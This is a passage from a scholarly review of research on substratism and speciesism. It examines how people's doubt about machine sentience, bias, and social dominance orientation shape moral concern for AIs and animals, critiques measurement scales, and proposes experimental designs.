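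In one experiment, 201 people saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a health store. Half read that she was human. The others read that she was a near-future robot that looked and moved exactly like a human and could pass as one in long conversations. Participants rated from 0 to 10 the extent to which she had consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. The average was 7.0 for the human and 1.7 for the robot. Participants also rated the robot as much less of a living organism, and those ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference between the two groups in how they expected to feel about the store.

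De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people irrationally deny mental qualities to robots because robots are not biological. Biology is a plausible explanation, since many interviewees who preferred humans to perfect robots eventually gave it as their reason. But the charge of irrationality goes too far, because participants were told that the robot behaves like a human and can do a human employee's job, but not that it feels anything. Searle's best-known thought experiment, which Schwitzgebel and Garza retell, concerns this gap between behavior and mind. A man who knows no Chinese looks up replies in an enormous table and passes them out of a room, and his readers take him for a fluent speaker. A participant who had this possibility in mind, or who agreed with Seth, would give the robot a low score for consciousness.

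A further experiment resembles Schwitzgebel and Garza's case of artificial people whose origin is later discovered. Some participants evaluated a store employee whom they believed to be human, then learned that she was a robot and evaluated her again. Their second evaluations averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.7 among people who knew from the start that she was a robot and 6.4 among people who believed throughout that she was human. Initially believing that the robot was human thus seemed to make no difference. However, the questions were about shopping, such as whether participants would visit the store, and a customer can prefer a human employee without thinking that a robot's interests count for less.

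The best evidence that beliefs about minds affect people's reactions to robots comes from an experiment in which 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who watched the first video believed more strongly that robots could eventually be conscious (6.4 versus 3.0), expected to be more comfortable around a humanoid robot in a store or restaurant, and were more interested in having one as a companion (3.5 versus 1.9). The researchers assigned the videos at random, so the videos caused these differences. These results are consistent with the idea that some of people's coldness toward robots comes from doubt that robots can be conscious, rather than from a fixed bias against silicon. But the experiment measured comfort, so it offers little evidence about whether moral concern would respond in the same way.

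### Doubt that serves a purpose

Doubt and bias are also hard to separate because people are sometimes skeptical when it is convenient. De Freitas and colleagues describe research in which people thought kangaroos were less able to suffer when the researchers labeled them as food animals. Admitting that the kangaroos could suffer would have made eating them uncomfortable.

The same thing seems to happen with robots. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues described perfectly human-like robots that worked in hazardous conditions. Participants became less willing to believe that the robots could understand they were being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. Whether a robot does dangerous work has no bearing on what it can understand, so at least some of this doubt was probably a way to avoid guilt.

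In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) draw a similar lesson from humans' history with animals. They argue that economic, social and psychological factors all shape what people believe about AI consciousness. For example, a company that sells a chatbot has a financial interest in how its customers see the chatbot's mind. If such motives are common, a researcher who controls for doubt about AI consciousness may remove some of the bias she is trying to measure.

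### The six-item scale and circularity

Pauketat and Anthis measured substratism in their 2022 survey with six statements that Ladak and others had used the year before. Substratism was among the strongest predictors of moral concern for AIs, but the two measures overlap, since one of the six statements was "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans."

This nearly restates one of the survey's main outcomes, whether fairness applies to artificial beings. The predictor and the outcome partly measure the same attitude, so a strong correlation between them was almost inevitable.

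The statement also doesn't specify why artificial beings count for less. Paul would agree if he thought that no machine could ever feel, and Hassan would agree because he puts humans first. Only Rita's agreement would reflect substratism. The scale's high reliability doesn't show that it measures substratism, since all three would answer consistently.

To measure Rita's attitude specifically, a statement has to mention what the machine is made of and assume that it can feel, for example, "If a computer felt pain exactly as I do, its pain would matter less because it isn't alive." Paul could reject this without changing his mind about machines. Hassan could reject it too, because his reason for withholding concern is that the computer isn't human. This statement would probably attract less agreement than the original and correlate less strongly with moral concern. But the correlation would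 be more informative, because it would link concern to a particular reason for withholding it.

De Freitas and colleagues included a nearly identical statement about robots in a four-item scale adapted from research on animals. They partly avoided the circularity by measuring attitudes two days before the main experiment and by using the scale to predict evaluations of a store, since the scale does not mention shopping. People with high scores evaluated the store less favorably if its employee was a robot rather than a human, whereas people with low scores evaluated it about equally in both cases. But the scale did not predict reactions to the robot that participants had first believed to be human, so the result may not be robust.

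### The eight-item scale

Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Substratism*, developed a more thorough measure. Their five preregistered studies had 2,129 participants in total.

The researchers began with a large pool of statements. A factor analysis in the first study indicated that a single factor described the answers best, and the researchers cut the pool to eight statements. Two further studies with new participants confirmed the single factor. People's scores varied widely and were related to how threatening they found AI and how much they interacted with it, but only weakly or not at all to other prejudices.

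In the last two studies, the scale predicted putting humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and charity donations. It also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition, presumably with high scorers less interested. These outcomes improve on the 2022 survey, which gave participants no AI charity to support.

The result for animals counts against Hassan's explanation. If the scale measured only loyalty to humans, high scorers would have no reason to prefer a dog to an AI, since neither is human. Doubt that AIs feel pain also predicts this preference, because nearly everyone believes that dogs feel pain and few people believe that AIs do. The result is therefore consistent with both Paul's and Rita's explanations.

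The single factor doesn't separate doubt that machines feel from bias against them either. If most people who doubt that machines feel also agree that machines matter less morally, the two will look like one attitude.

Measuring choices also reduces the circularity but doesn't eliminate it. If a person says that AIs matter less and then gives her money to humans, her choice shows that she meant what she said and that the scale measures something real. It doesn't explain why she holds that view. To show that substratism explains low concern, researchers would need to find that the scale predicts choices among people who agree about how much the AI can feel.

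### What people think of digital humans

Evidence on digital copies of people suggests that doubt is the larger part of the explanation. In an online study, 400 Americans imagined computers that simulate human bodies and brains in exact detail. The description gave these digital humans exactly the same capacity to suffer as biological humans. Participants then rated digital humans and chimpanzees on scales where 100 meant equal to a typical human.

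| Average rating before any persuasion | Chimpanzees | Digital humans |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 53.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 76.6 |
| Badness of harming them | 83.9 | 44.4 |

Participants apparently accepted that digital humans would be intelligent but did not believe what the description said about suffering. The researchers concluded that low concern for digital humans came mainly from this doubt rather than "pure substratism".

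The study's figures support a more cautious version of this claim. In a regression that held perceived intelligence fixed, each additional point of perceived suffering was associated with a 0.65-point increase in how bad people thought it was to harm the being. Digital humans scored 33.6 points lower than chimpanzees on suffering, which would account for about 22 points of the 39.5-point gap in harm ratings. Digital humans' higher intelligence ratings should have narrowed the gap by about 2 points. This leaves roughly 20 points, or half the gap, that beliefs about suffering and intelligence don't explain.

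Some of those 20 points may be due to substratism. Loyalty to humans is an unlikely explanation, since chimpanzees aren't human and a digital human arguably is. Participants may also have assumed that a digital human could be restored from a backup. A single rating of suffering measures a person's beliefs imprecisely, which tends to understate the importance of doubt about suffering. Doubt could therefore contribute well over half.

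The study also tested whether GPT-4o could persuade participants that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming any other human. After four exchanges, their ratings of harm rose from 44.4 to 56.9 and their ratings of suffering from 53.7 to 63.7. Based on the regression, a 10-point rise in perceived suffering would account for about half of the rise in harm ratings. Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the survey showed them their earlier ratings and invited them to make changes. Still, a deep-seated prejudice would probably not have shifted so much in such a short conversation.

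*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five preregistered experiments with 3,455 people. Participants imagined future AIs whose behavior, appearance and functioning were indistinguishable from a human's, but on average rated them only about as conscious as an ant. Ratings were higher if the AI was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and rose most when a human had gradually turned into the AI while keeping memories and other psychological traits.

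People saw more consciousness in a digital brain copy than in an ordinary AI, even though both can run on the same chips. This fits poorly with the idea that people simply dismiss whatever isn't biological. It also fits poorly with a strict version of Seth's view, on which copying a brain's computations should make no difference. People seem to rely partly on whether the AI has a history or structure that they associate with conscious beings. But these are ratings of consciousness, and people who consider a digital copy conscious might still give it less moral weight.

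### A design that would separate bias from doubt

The study of digital humans showed that telling participants a machine can feel is not enough to convince them. Researchers need to vary participants' beliefs about whether an entity can feel separately from what it is made of, and check whether the descriptions changed those beliefs as intended.

Imaginary aliens would be useful for testing this bias, as they were in the experiments by Mazor and colleagues on which group to save from a fire. One species could have bodies of flesh and the other bodies of silicon, with both having evolved naturally on their own planets. Neither would be human, artificial or able to copy itself, so loyalty to humans, dislike of artificial things and assumptions about backups would be unlikely to explain any difference in people's moral concern for them.

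The researcher would also randomly vary the evidence that each species feels pain. Some participants would read only that its members cry out when injured. Others would read that they nurse their injuries, give up food to avoid pain, and have convinced skeptical scientists that they suffer. Everyone would rate how much the species can suffer and give the smallest number of its members they would save instead of ten members of the other species.

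If people favor the flesh aliens only because they doubt that silicon aliens can suffer, the preference should shrink as the evidence for silicon suffering improves, and disappear once people think the two species suffer equally. If people still need 13 silicon aliens to outweigh ten flesh aliens at that point, the extra three measure substratism. Randomly varying the evidence avoids relying only on participants who happen to think the two species suffer equally. People who are readily convinced that silicon aliens can suffer may also be unusually sympathetic to them.

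A researcher could also test whether doubt about silicon aliens' pain is motivated. Some participants would read that humans profit from mining the aliens for their materials, and others would read that humans have no use for them. Both groups would see the same evidence about pain. If the first group thought the aliens suffered less, their doubt would serve their interests, and the researcher should not treat it as an alternative to bias.

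## Speciesism and what its scales measure

Speciesism means giving a being different moral weight because of its species. The word dates from the 1970s, and psychologists have since written questionnaires to measure how speciesist people are. These questionnaires have the same problem as the substratism scales, because a person may give animals little weight for reasons other than their species.

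### Equal pain in a horse and a person

Peter Singer popularized the concept of speciesism and defined it strictly, based on the principle that similar interests deserve similar weight no matter who has them, which he calls equal consideration of interests. If a horse and a person feel the same amount of pain, the two pains matter equally, and anyone who gives the horse's pain less weight merely because of its species is a speciesist. Piazza, in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, emphasizes that on Singer's account speciesism occurs only when the interests at stake are equivalent.

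The principle doesn't require people to treat horses and humans alike. A slap that makes a child cry may hardly bother a horse, so slapping the child is worse. Horses also have no interest in voting, so denying them the vote doesn't wrong them.

*What Is Speciesism?* (Horta, 2010) counts both lesser consideration and worse treatment as speciesism, but only when they are unjustified. A psychologist using this definition would have to settle an ethical argument before deciding who is a speciesist. Psychologists therefore usually leave out "unjustified" and study whether people value beings differently because of their species.

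Speciesism is easily confused with the belief that animals feel less than humans do, and with approval of using animals. Suppose a horse and its rider each break a leg, and there is only one dose of painkiller. Nina would give it to the rider because she thinks horses feel less pain. She may be wrong about horses, but that doesn't make her a speciesist. Omar believes both are in equal pain but would still give it to the rider because he thinks a horse's pain matters less, which makes him a speciesist. Lucy would toss a coin, yet she approves of riding because she thinks horses enjoy it, so a person can approve of using animals without being a speciesist. A speciesist can also oppose some uses of animals. Omar, for example, might oppose horse racing because he thinks entertainment isn't worth even a horse's pain.

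### How the Speciesism Scale was built

The most widely used measure is the Speciesism Scale, which Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) developed and tested in five studies in *The Moral Standing of Animals*. They wrote 27 statements after consulting experts who included Singer and Horta, and 1,108 Americans rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. A factor analysis separated the statements into a larger group about the moral standing of animals and various uses of them, and a smaller group about whether it is wrong to eat animal products. The two groups were only moderately related (a correlation of −.35), so many people who object to other uses of animals apparently see little wrong with eating them.

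The researchers kept ten statements from the larger group, then cut the list to six because some overlapped. Cronbach's alpha was .81, and the average score was 3.6, slightly on the non-speciesist side of the midpoint.

In the second study, 333 people completed the scale twice, four weeks apart, and their scores correlated at .88. This is about as high as the scale's reliability allows, so people's scores hardly changed relative to one another. But we can't tell from this stability what the scale measures, since a scale that measured only opinions about circuses would probably give stable scores too. The third study linked speciesism to racism and sexism, among other attitudes.

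### Donations, envelopes and snacks

The last two studies tested whether the scale predicts what people do. In the fourth study, 140 Americans divided 100 points between pairs of charities, knowing that the researchers would donate $100 according to everyone's choices. Because both charities in each pair could spare one individual a day of suffering for $10, the task closely resembled Singer's case of equal pain.

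| Pair of charities | Average split | Extra variance explained by the Speciesism Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 68 to 32 | 17% |
| Humans with severe mental disabilities or chimpanzees | 72 to 28 | 7% |
| Dogs or pigs | 69 to 31 | 7% |

The last column shows what the scale added after the researchers controlled for demographics, empathy, preference for social hierarchy, and beliefs about each group's intelligence and capacity to suffer. The second pair is the most informative because participants rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent than the disabled humans and about equally able to suffer, but still gave the humans most of the money.

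Caviola and colleagues conclude that beliefs about animal minds do not fully explain such choices, which seems right. But participants filled in the scale after dividing the money, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit how they had divided it.

In the fifth study, 99 students at a British university chose between two sealed envelopes and gave feedback on the charity material inside. One charity ran shelters for homeless people and the other sought legal rights for chimpanzees. The 33 students who chose the chimpanzee charity averaged 2.7 on the scale, compared with 3.3 for the others. With other factors held fixed, each additional point on the scale made the odds of choosing the homeless charity about three times as high. (The article's text gives an increase of 195%, but its table implies 243%.) The result is less impressive because one of the scale's six statements is that chimpanzees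 should have basic legal rights, so students who agreed with it had already endorsed the chimpanzee charity's cause.

The researchers then offered the students a snack. Those who took beef jerky or pork crackling averaged 3.5 on the scale, and those who took peanuts or rice crackers averaged 3.0. The difference was statistically significant, but not after the researchers added their controls (p = .07). They also had not asked who was vegetarian. The evidence that the scale predicts food choices is therefore weak.

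### The 2026 dispute

In August 2026, Piazza argued that the Speciesism Scale mostly doesn't measure speciesism. By his count, five of its six statements ask whether people approve of exploiting animals, and only one, "Morally, animals always count for less than humans," resembles a judgment about equality. The substratism scale includes the same statement, with "artificial beings" in place of "animals".

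The table lists the six statements in shortened form, each with a reason why someone who accepts Singer's principle might still give the answer that the scale scores as speciesist.

| Statement | Possible reason other than speciesism |
|---|---|
| Animals always count for less than humans | Animals have simpler minds and feel less |
| Humans may use animals however they want | Animals feel nothing |
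| Keeping animals in circuses is acceptable | Circuses treat their animals well |
| Trading animals like possessions is acceptable | A change of owner does an animal no harm |
| Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights (disagreement counts as speciesist) | Laws against cruelty would protect them better |
| Medical experiments that we would not do on any human are acceptable on animals | Animals suffer less because they don't know what is coming |

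Piazza's count is slightly harsh, because the statement about chimpanzees concerns legal protection and the one about experiments compares animals with humans. But none of the six statements covers a case in which an animal and a human have equally strong interests.

The original pool of 27 statements included some that were closer to Singer's principle. One was that reducing animals' suffering is morally as important as reducing human suffering. The researchers left it out of the final scale, although it was more strongly related to the main factor than two of the statements they kept. Another was that some beings matter more than others just because of their species. The researchers dropped it because it overlapped with the statement that animals always count for less. They wanted concrete statements because these are easier to understand and can identify people who reject speciesism in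 the abstract but accept it in practice. But they warned that concrete statements also bring in factual beliefs, for example about how much circus animals suffer.

Piazza also cites a 2021 Spanish study in which scores on the Speciesism Scale correlated so highly with those on the Animal Attitude Scale, a general measure of attitudes to animal use, that the two could not be distinguished. Suárez Yera's *Conceptualización y Medida del Especismo en el Contexto Español* (2020) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same research, with 215 participants. She regarded both scales as measures of general attitudes toward animals, so she took the high correlations as a sign that they worked. Piazza considers such correlations a failure because he wants speciesism to be something that could explain those attitudes.

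The two attitudes may be different even though they are highly correlated. Omar's view of equal pain and his view of circuses, for example, could be separate views that usually go together. But researchers can't use a scale that mixes them to test whether one leads to the other, because the scale already counts approval of exploiting animals as speciesism.

Piazza was replying to a comment published that February under the same main title. In it, Schenk, Agranov and Özakay agree that researchers use "speciesism" for several different things, but they want measures to cover this variety. They point out that studies differ in three respects:

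- the animals they ask about, which are usually pets and farm animals
- the comparison they make, either between humans and animals or between different animals, such as dogs and pigs
- the kind of discrimination, which may be a belief about moral worth or support for a harmful practice

People's views of animals' moral worth don't always match the practices they accept. Many people care about animals but eat them, and some who rank humans higher still object to exploiting animals. Schenk and colleagues therefore suggest a more comprehensive measure that covers both moral worth and practices across many species.

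The two sides disagree less than their proposals suggest. Schenk and colleagues also distrust concrete statements, and would rather ask whether it is wrong to let animals suffer for human gain than whether it is wrong to use them in laboratories. A broad measure would be useful for describing how people regard animals if it reported a separate score for each attitude, since a single total would bring back the problem Piazza raised. His narrower concept is better for explaining why people give some beings less moral weight.

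Piazza's suggested items don't fully capture Singer's concept of speciesism. One is "When human interests conflict with animal interests, human interests should always be given priority." A respondent could agree with this because she thinks human interests are always stronger. Another item is about whether killing whales for food is worse than killing sharks, and a respondent might say yes because she believes whales are more intelligent. An item that matched Singer's concept would have to make the interests equal, as in "If a horse and a person are in equal pain, relieving the person's pain is more important."

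### Humans first

Experiments can present beings as equal more convincingly than a questionnaire can. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) did this in six studies with 2,217 American participants. The first study described humans with cognitive impairments as having exactly the same mental capacities as chimpanzees and an equal capacity to suffer. A human and a chimpanzee had caught a deadly disease, and participants said which one they should save if they could save only one, or that saving either was equally right.

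The researchers excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities clearly below those of the equivalent humans. The main analysis kept people who doubted only that the chimpanzees could suffer as much, but excluding them too did not change the pattern of results. Of the 250 people in the main analysis, 77% put the human first when the human and the chimpanzee both had lower capacities, and 78% did when both had higher capacities. About a fifth thought saving either was equally right, and only 2% to 3% chose the chimpanzee.

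Mental capacity also mattered, but less than species. When the human had higher capacities than the chimpanzee, 86% put the human first. When the chimpanzee had higher capacities, 66% still did. The second study included imaginary chimpanzees at least as intelligent as ordinary people. At equal capacity, 70% favored the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 53% favored the human and 29% the chimpanzee.

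People who scored higher on the Speciesism Scale were more inclined to save the human, even when the human and the animal had equal capacity. This is evidence for the scale because it shows that scores are related to the preference Singer had in mind, even though the scale's statements may be mostly about using animals.

These dilemmas still don't isolate the moral weight people give to each being. Participants may have thought the human would live longer or leave behind a grieving family. They may also have favored humans out of loyalty, without thinking that a chimpanzee's life matters less in itself. Caviola and colleagues tested for loyalty by changing who did the rescuing. When a human had food for either trapped humans or trapped chimpanzees, 79% of participants said the humans should get it. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said it should feed the chimpanzees. Many participants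 seem to think each species should help its own members. But if loyalty were the whole explanation, the two percentages should have been about equal, so some participants apparently thought humans matter more no matter who the rescuer is.

Caviola, Wilks and colleagues note in *Becoming speciesist* that children put humans ahead of animals less than adults do. At least part of the preference for humans may therefore be learned.

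### Beings that nobody farms

Other studies in *Humans first* replaced the animals with imaginary extraterrestrials called Atlans. Participants put humans ahead of Atlans less often (55% to 60%) than they put humans ahead of monkeys described as having the same capacities (85%). In the last study, 57% were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, compared with 35% for an Atlan. Doubt about monkeys' minds doesn't obviously explain the difference, because participants had rated the mental capacities of typical monkeys and Atlans about equally. However, they saw monkeys as much more animal-like.

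Caviola and colleagues call this finding exploratory and suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals. One possible reason is that people are used to treating animals, but not extraterrestrials, as inferior. Another is that a highly intelligent monkey is harder to imagine than a highly intelligent alien.

If habit is the reason, scores on existing speciesism scales may predict little about how someone would treat a being that nobody farms or eats. A man who grew up on a mink farm may agree that "Breeding animals for their skins is a legitimate use of animals," a statement from a 2016 scale by Dhont and colleagues that Piazza also criticizes. He may agree out of loyalty to his parents or because he believes the mink don't suffer much, and neither would give him a reason to mistreat an Atlan or a robot. Similarly, a woman who campaigns against circuses because she loves elephants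 may feel no concern for an Atlan or a robot.

Over half of the participants still put humans ahead of Atlans, so some of the bias evidently extends to beings that people have never used. Questions about equal pain would detect this bias better than questions about circuses and fur, which have no obvious equivalent for an Atlan or a chatbot. Researchers can ask about equal pain for any being that might feel pain.

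## Generalized prejudice and the rejection of machine minds

The word "speciesism" deliberately echoes racism and sexism. Psychologists have asked whether these attitudes are also correlated, so that someone who looks down on other races is more likely to look down on animals. If so, the same person might also look down on machines, and a questionnaire about prejudice toward human groups could help predict who rejects the idea of machine minds.

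### Why prejudices go together

A man who resents immigrants is more likely than average to look down on women and gay people. Psychologists call this tendency generalized prejudice, and Gordon Allport described it in 1954. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which one underlying factor accounted for 50% to 60% of the variance in different forms of prejudice. The remaining variance presumably has more specific sources, such as a feud between two neighboring towns.

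Most explanations of generalized prejudice rely on two dispositions. Social dominance orientation (SDO) is a preference for a society in which some groups stand above others. People with high SDO agree with statements like "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for conformity, traditional values and deference to authority. One statement used to measure it begins, "The established authorities generally turn out to be right about things," and describes radicals as loudmouths.

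A person can have one disposition without the other. For example, someone may want their own group to dominate others but care nothing for tradition, or may insist on obedience without thinking that any group is inferior.

Prejudice may also be less general than the term "generalized prejudice" suggests. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2024) describes evidence that Americans' prejudices form three partly separate types, against marginalized groups such as immigrants, unconventional groups such as atheists, and privileged groups such as politicians. A preference for hierarchy gives people an obvious reason to look down on immigrants but not to resent politicians. It is unclear which type prejudice against AI would belong to.

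### Where speciesism fits

In their third study, Caviola and colleagues had 242 Americans complete the Speciesism Scale and several established questionnaires on prejudice and personality. The table shows how strongly each attitude correlated with speciesism, both overall and among people with the same level of SDO.

| Attitude | Correlation with speciesism | With SDO held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SDO | .42 | |
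| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | .14 | −.08 |
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |

All three prejudices correlated with speciesism, but none very strongly. Sexism shared about 17% of its variance with speciesism, and homophobia only 3%. Men scored higher on speciesism than women (3.8 against 2.9). If men also scored higher on sexism, that may explain some of the correlation between sexism and speciesism. The correlation between speciesism and authoritarianism was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

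The last column bears on the Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model, which Dhont, Hodson and Leite proposed in 2016. The model holds that the same desire for hierarchy leads people to rank some humans above others and all humans above animals. Racism and speciesism would then be correlated because SDO contributes to both, and the correlation should disappear among people with equal SDO. In the table, controlling for SDO reduces the correlation from .32 to .01.

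However, the table's figures imply that racism and SDO correlated at about .75 in this sample. Agreeing that some groups of people are inferior is already close to expressing racism. Controlling for SDO therefore also removes most of the variation in racism, so it is not surprising that little connection between racism and speciesism remains.

This overlap was smaller in a study of 191 Canadian psychology students, most of them women. Dhont, Hodson and colleagues (2014), in *Social Dominance Orientation Connects Prejudicial Human-Human and Human-Animal Relations*, measured ethnic prejudice by asking how favorably the students felt toward groups such as immigrants, Black people and Muslims. Ethnic prejudice correlated at .45 with SDO and at .34 with speciesism, and SDO correlated at .56 with speciesism. (These figures are corrected for unreliable measurement, which makes them larger than ordinary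 correlations.)

If SDO were the only connection between ethnic prejudice and speciesism, they should correlate at about .45 × .56, or .25. The actual correlation is .09 higher. The partial correlation rescales this excess to the variation that SDO leaves unexplained:

(.34 − .45 × .56) / √((1 − .45²)(1 − .56²)) = .12

This did not differ significantly from zero. By contrast, controlling for ethnic prejudice reduced the correlation between SDO and speciesism only from .56 to .49. SDO is therefore a better candidate than ethnic prejudice for what the attitudes have in common.

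This doesn't show that SDO causes the other two. A child who sees her parents treat both animals and minorities as inferior might learn those attitudes first and later come to favor hierarchy in general. The speciesism questionnaire asked mostly about practices such as fur farming and zoos, so Piazza's criticism applies to it. SDO may also not fully explain the connection, since a 2019 study by Jackson, which Jaeger reviews, found that speciesism still predicted prejudice against humans after controlling for SDO.

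### Larger and more varied samples

Most of this research used students or online volunteers from English-speaking countries. Jaeger instead analyzed existing surveys. In the first, from 2008, 56,759 people in 46 European countries said which of 15 groups they would not like as neighbors and how much they agreed that "Humans were meant to rule over nature."

The link was small. In an earlier version of *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, Jaeger (2023) found that people who didn't want a neighbor of another race scored about 0.11 points higher on the four-point question about nature, and still 0.09 points higher after controls for sex, age, education, income, religion and politics. The question is also a crude measure of speciesism, because a Christian might agree with it if she thinks God gave humans responsibility for animals. Religious respondents did tend to agree more.

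A second sample of 1,566 Dutch people answered more relevant questions. Those with stronger prejudice against immigrants viewed eating meat from conventional farms more positively (a correlation of .22) and were less willing to eat meat substitutes (−.22). They also ate meat slightly more often (.12). Eight of the 11 relationships that Jaeger tested remained significant after controlling for other variables.

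Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 5% of the variance. The correlations were weakest for the two questions that seem closest to moral concern. Prejudice correlated at .09 with the belief that eating this meat is morally acceptable and at −.08 with feeling guilty about it, and neither relationship held after the controls were added. People who dislike immigrants may eat more meat partly because of custom or taste, without giving animals' interests less weight.

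### The argument for extending this to machines

Someone who accepts the social dominance model has a simple argument for expecting prejudiced people to reject machine minds:

1. A disposition such as SDO lowers a person's concern for all groups that he or she sees as low in status.
2. People see AIs as a low-status group.

People with a high social dominance orientation, who also tend to be prejudiced against other humans, should therefore show less concern for AIs and be more likely to deny that AIs have minds. Caviola and colleagues describe research suggesting that people attribute fewer mental states to human groups they look down on, and that denying animals' capacity to suffer can reduce concern for them. Prejudice might similarly lead people to deny that a chatbot has a mind, which might reduce their concern for it.

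The evidence for the first premise is moderate at best. SDO correlates with lower concern for many human groups and for animals, but in the study by Caviola and colleagues it left over 80% of the variance in speciesism unexplained. Empathic concern correlated with speciesism slightly more strongly than SDO did, and most of that correlation remained after controlling for SDO. Someone may therefore neglect animals because she isn't moved by their suffering, even if she has no interest in hierarchy.

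There is some experimental evidence that concern for different groups is connected. In research from 2012 that Caviola and colleagues describe, pointing out similarities between animals and humans reduced speciesism and increased concern for marginalized people. One explanation is that people degrade others by comparing them to animals, as when racists call Black people apes, and the comparison is less degrading if animals matter too. But the experiment changed how people saw animals, not how much they liked hierarchy, so it doesn't show that SDO lowers concern for every low-status group, or that similar reasoning would apply to AIs.

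The second premise is harder to assess because "low-status" can mean either having little moral standing or belonging to an oppressed group. People grant AIs very little moral standing, as the earlier ratings of ChatGPT and other systems showed, but they also grant little to toasters, which they don't see as an oppressed group. SDO concerns how groups should rank relative to each other, so it probably affects concern for AIs only if people see AIs as beings with interests of their own that could compete with human interests.

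Animals fit this description better. Even someone who thinks pigs exist for humans to eat knows that a pig wants food and tries to escape pain. People who use the pig for their own ends override what it wants, and they can justify this by believing that humans are superior. A person who thinks her navigation app wants nothing doesn't need to justify using it.

### The weak correlation between SDO and substratism

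Direct tests of the argument's conclusion have so far given mostly negative results. In their 2022 survey, Pauketat and Anthis expected people with higher social dominance orientation (SDO) to show less moral concern for AIs. SDO correlated with substratism at only .16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance. In the study by Caviola and colleagues, SDO correlated with speciesism at .42, or about 18% of the variance.

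Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Given the sample sizes, the 95% confidence interval is about .04 to .27 for the first correlation and about .31 to .52 for the second. Unreliable measurement doesn't explain it either, because correcting for the reliability of the SDO and substratism scales raises the first correlation only from .16 to about .19.

SDO also failed to predict the three main outcomes in the survey once Pauketat and Anthis controlled for other characteristics.

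| Outcome | Coefficient for SDO (β) |
|---|---|
| Perceived mind in future AIs | −.10 |
| Exclusion of AIs from fairness | .02 |
| Breadth of the moral circle | −.02 |

None of these coefficients was significant. The first is the most relevant to the rejection of machine minds and is in the expected direction. Its confidence interval extends to about −.24, so a modest effect is still possible. The researchers also controlled for political views, which could hide some of SDO's influence because people with high SDO tend to be more conservative. The correlation of .16 doesn't have this problem because they calculated it without controls.

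Scores on the eight-item scale from 2026 had little or no relation to other prejudices or to their underlying causes. *Substratism* therefore concludes that the bias probably has some psychological explanations of its own. This evidence is more persuasive than the 2022 result alone because the researchers used a better scale and different participants.

### Too little variation in SDO

The correlation in 2022 may have been weak because the sample contained too few people who strongly favor hierarchy. The participants were mostly liberal, and their SDO scores averaged 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If nearly everyone in a sample rejects hierarchy, SDO can't explain much of how they differ.

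But the Canadian students' SDO scores had an even lower average (2.1) and a smaller standard deviation (1.0), and they still predicted speciesism well. The correlation would have been about .45 without the correction for unreliable measurement.

A calculation also suggests that limited variation in SDO can't be the full explanation. If the correlation in a sample is *r*, and the standard deviation of SDO is *u* times as large in the wider population, the correlation there should be about *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). For .16 to become .42, *u* would have to be about 2.9, giving SDO a standard deviation of 3.6. But the largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 7 is 3, which would require half the population to choose 1 and the other half 7.

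The formula assumes that each additional point of SDO has the same effect. If SDO reduces concern for AIs only among people with very high scores, a liberal sample could miss most of the effect. The survey may also have been a poor test of SDO in general. SDO didn't predict the breadth of people's moral circles, even though that scale included a refugee, a person of a different religion and a chicken, and SDO ought to lower concern for at least some of these. Researchers should repeat the survey with people from across the political spectrum.

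### Tools and rivals

Another explanation is that many people probably see AIs as tools rather than as a subordinate group, and social dominance orientation (SDO) gives people no particular reason to dislike tools. Someone who wants their own group on top might even welcome AI as a way to keep it there.

Others may see AIs as rivals, perhaps more capable ones, and it isn't obvious how social dominance orientation (SDO) would affect these people's attitudes. One statement on the scale used by Dhont and colleagues is "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups." Someone who agrees might resist AIs to keep humans dominant, or might think that a more intelligent being has earned a higher rank. If both reactions are common, they would partly cancel out in a correlation.

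De Freitas and colleagues offer indirect evidence that people's preference for humans over robots doesn't depend on seeing robots as incompetent. In one additional experiment, participants still favored humans over perfectly human-like robots after being reminded of the robots' advantages, such as better memory. In another, the preference persisted when the robots did purely mechanical work that involved no contact with customers. The experiments didn't test whether participants saw robots as tools, subordinates or rivals.

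A researcher could test this by describing the same robots to some participants as equipment, to others as a class of servants who would prefer to be free, and to others as competitors with humans for important positions. If SDO works as the social dominance model proposes, it should predict low concern most strongly when the robots are described as servants.

### Doubt about sentience

The correlation may also be weak because the substratism scales partly measure doubt that machines can feel. An egalitarian and a racist can share this doubt, which would raise both their scores for a reason unrelated to their views on hierarchy.

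A scale that mixes true bias against machines with doubt could correlate with SDO at only .16 even if true bias correlated with SDO at .42, as speciesism does. This would happen if doubt were uncorrelated with SDO and true bias accounted for about 15% of the variance in the scale's scores, with doubt accounting for the rest. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show that the correlation of .16 is compatible with a real connection between prejudice against humans and prejudice against machines.

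One objection is that speciesism correlates with social dominance orientation (SDO) even though people also differ in how much they think animals feel. But few people believe that a dog or pig feels nothing, as people often do about machines. Someone who is sure that a machine feels nothing doesn't have to decide how much its feelings would count.

Doubt seems the most likely of these explanations, given the earlier evidence that people often refuse to believe descriptions of machines that feel. It overlaps with the idea that people see AIs as tools, since people who think of something as a mere tool usually think it feels nothing. Studying only people who accept that a particular AI can suffer would largely remove doubt as an explanation. But if people with high SDO doubt machine minds because it suits them, this would also exclude some of the most prejudiced participants.

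### Machines as a common outgroup

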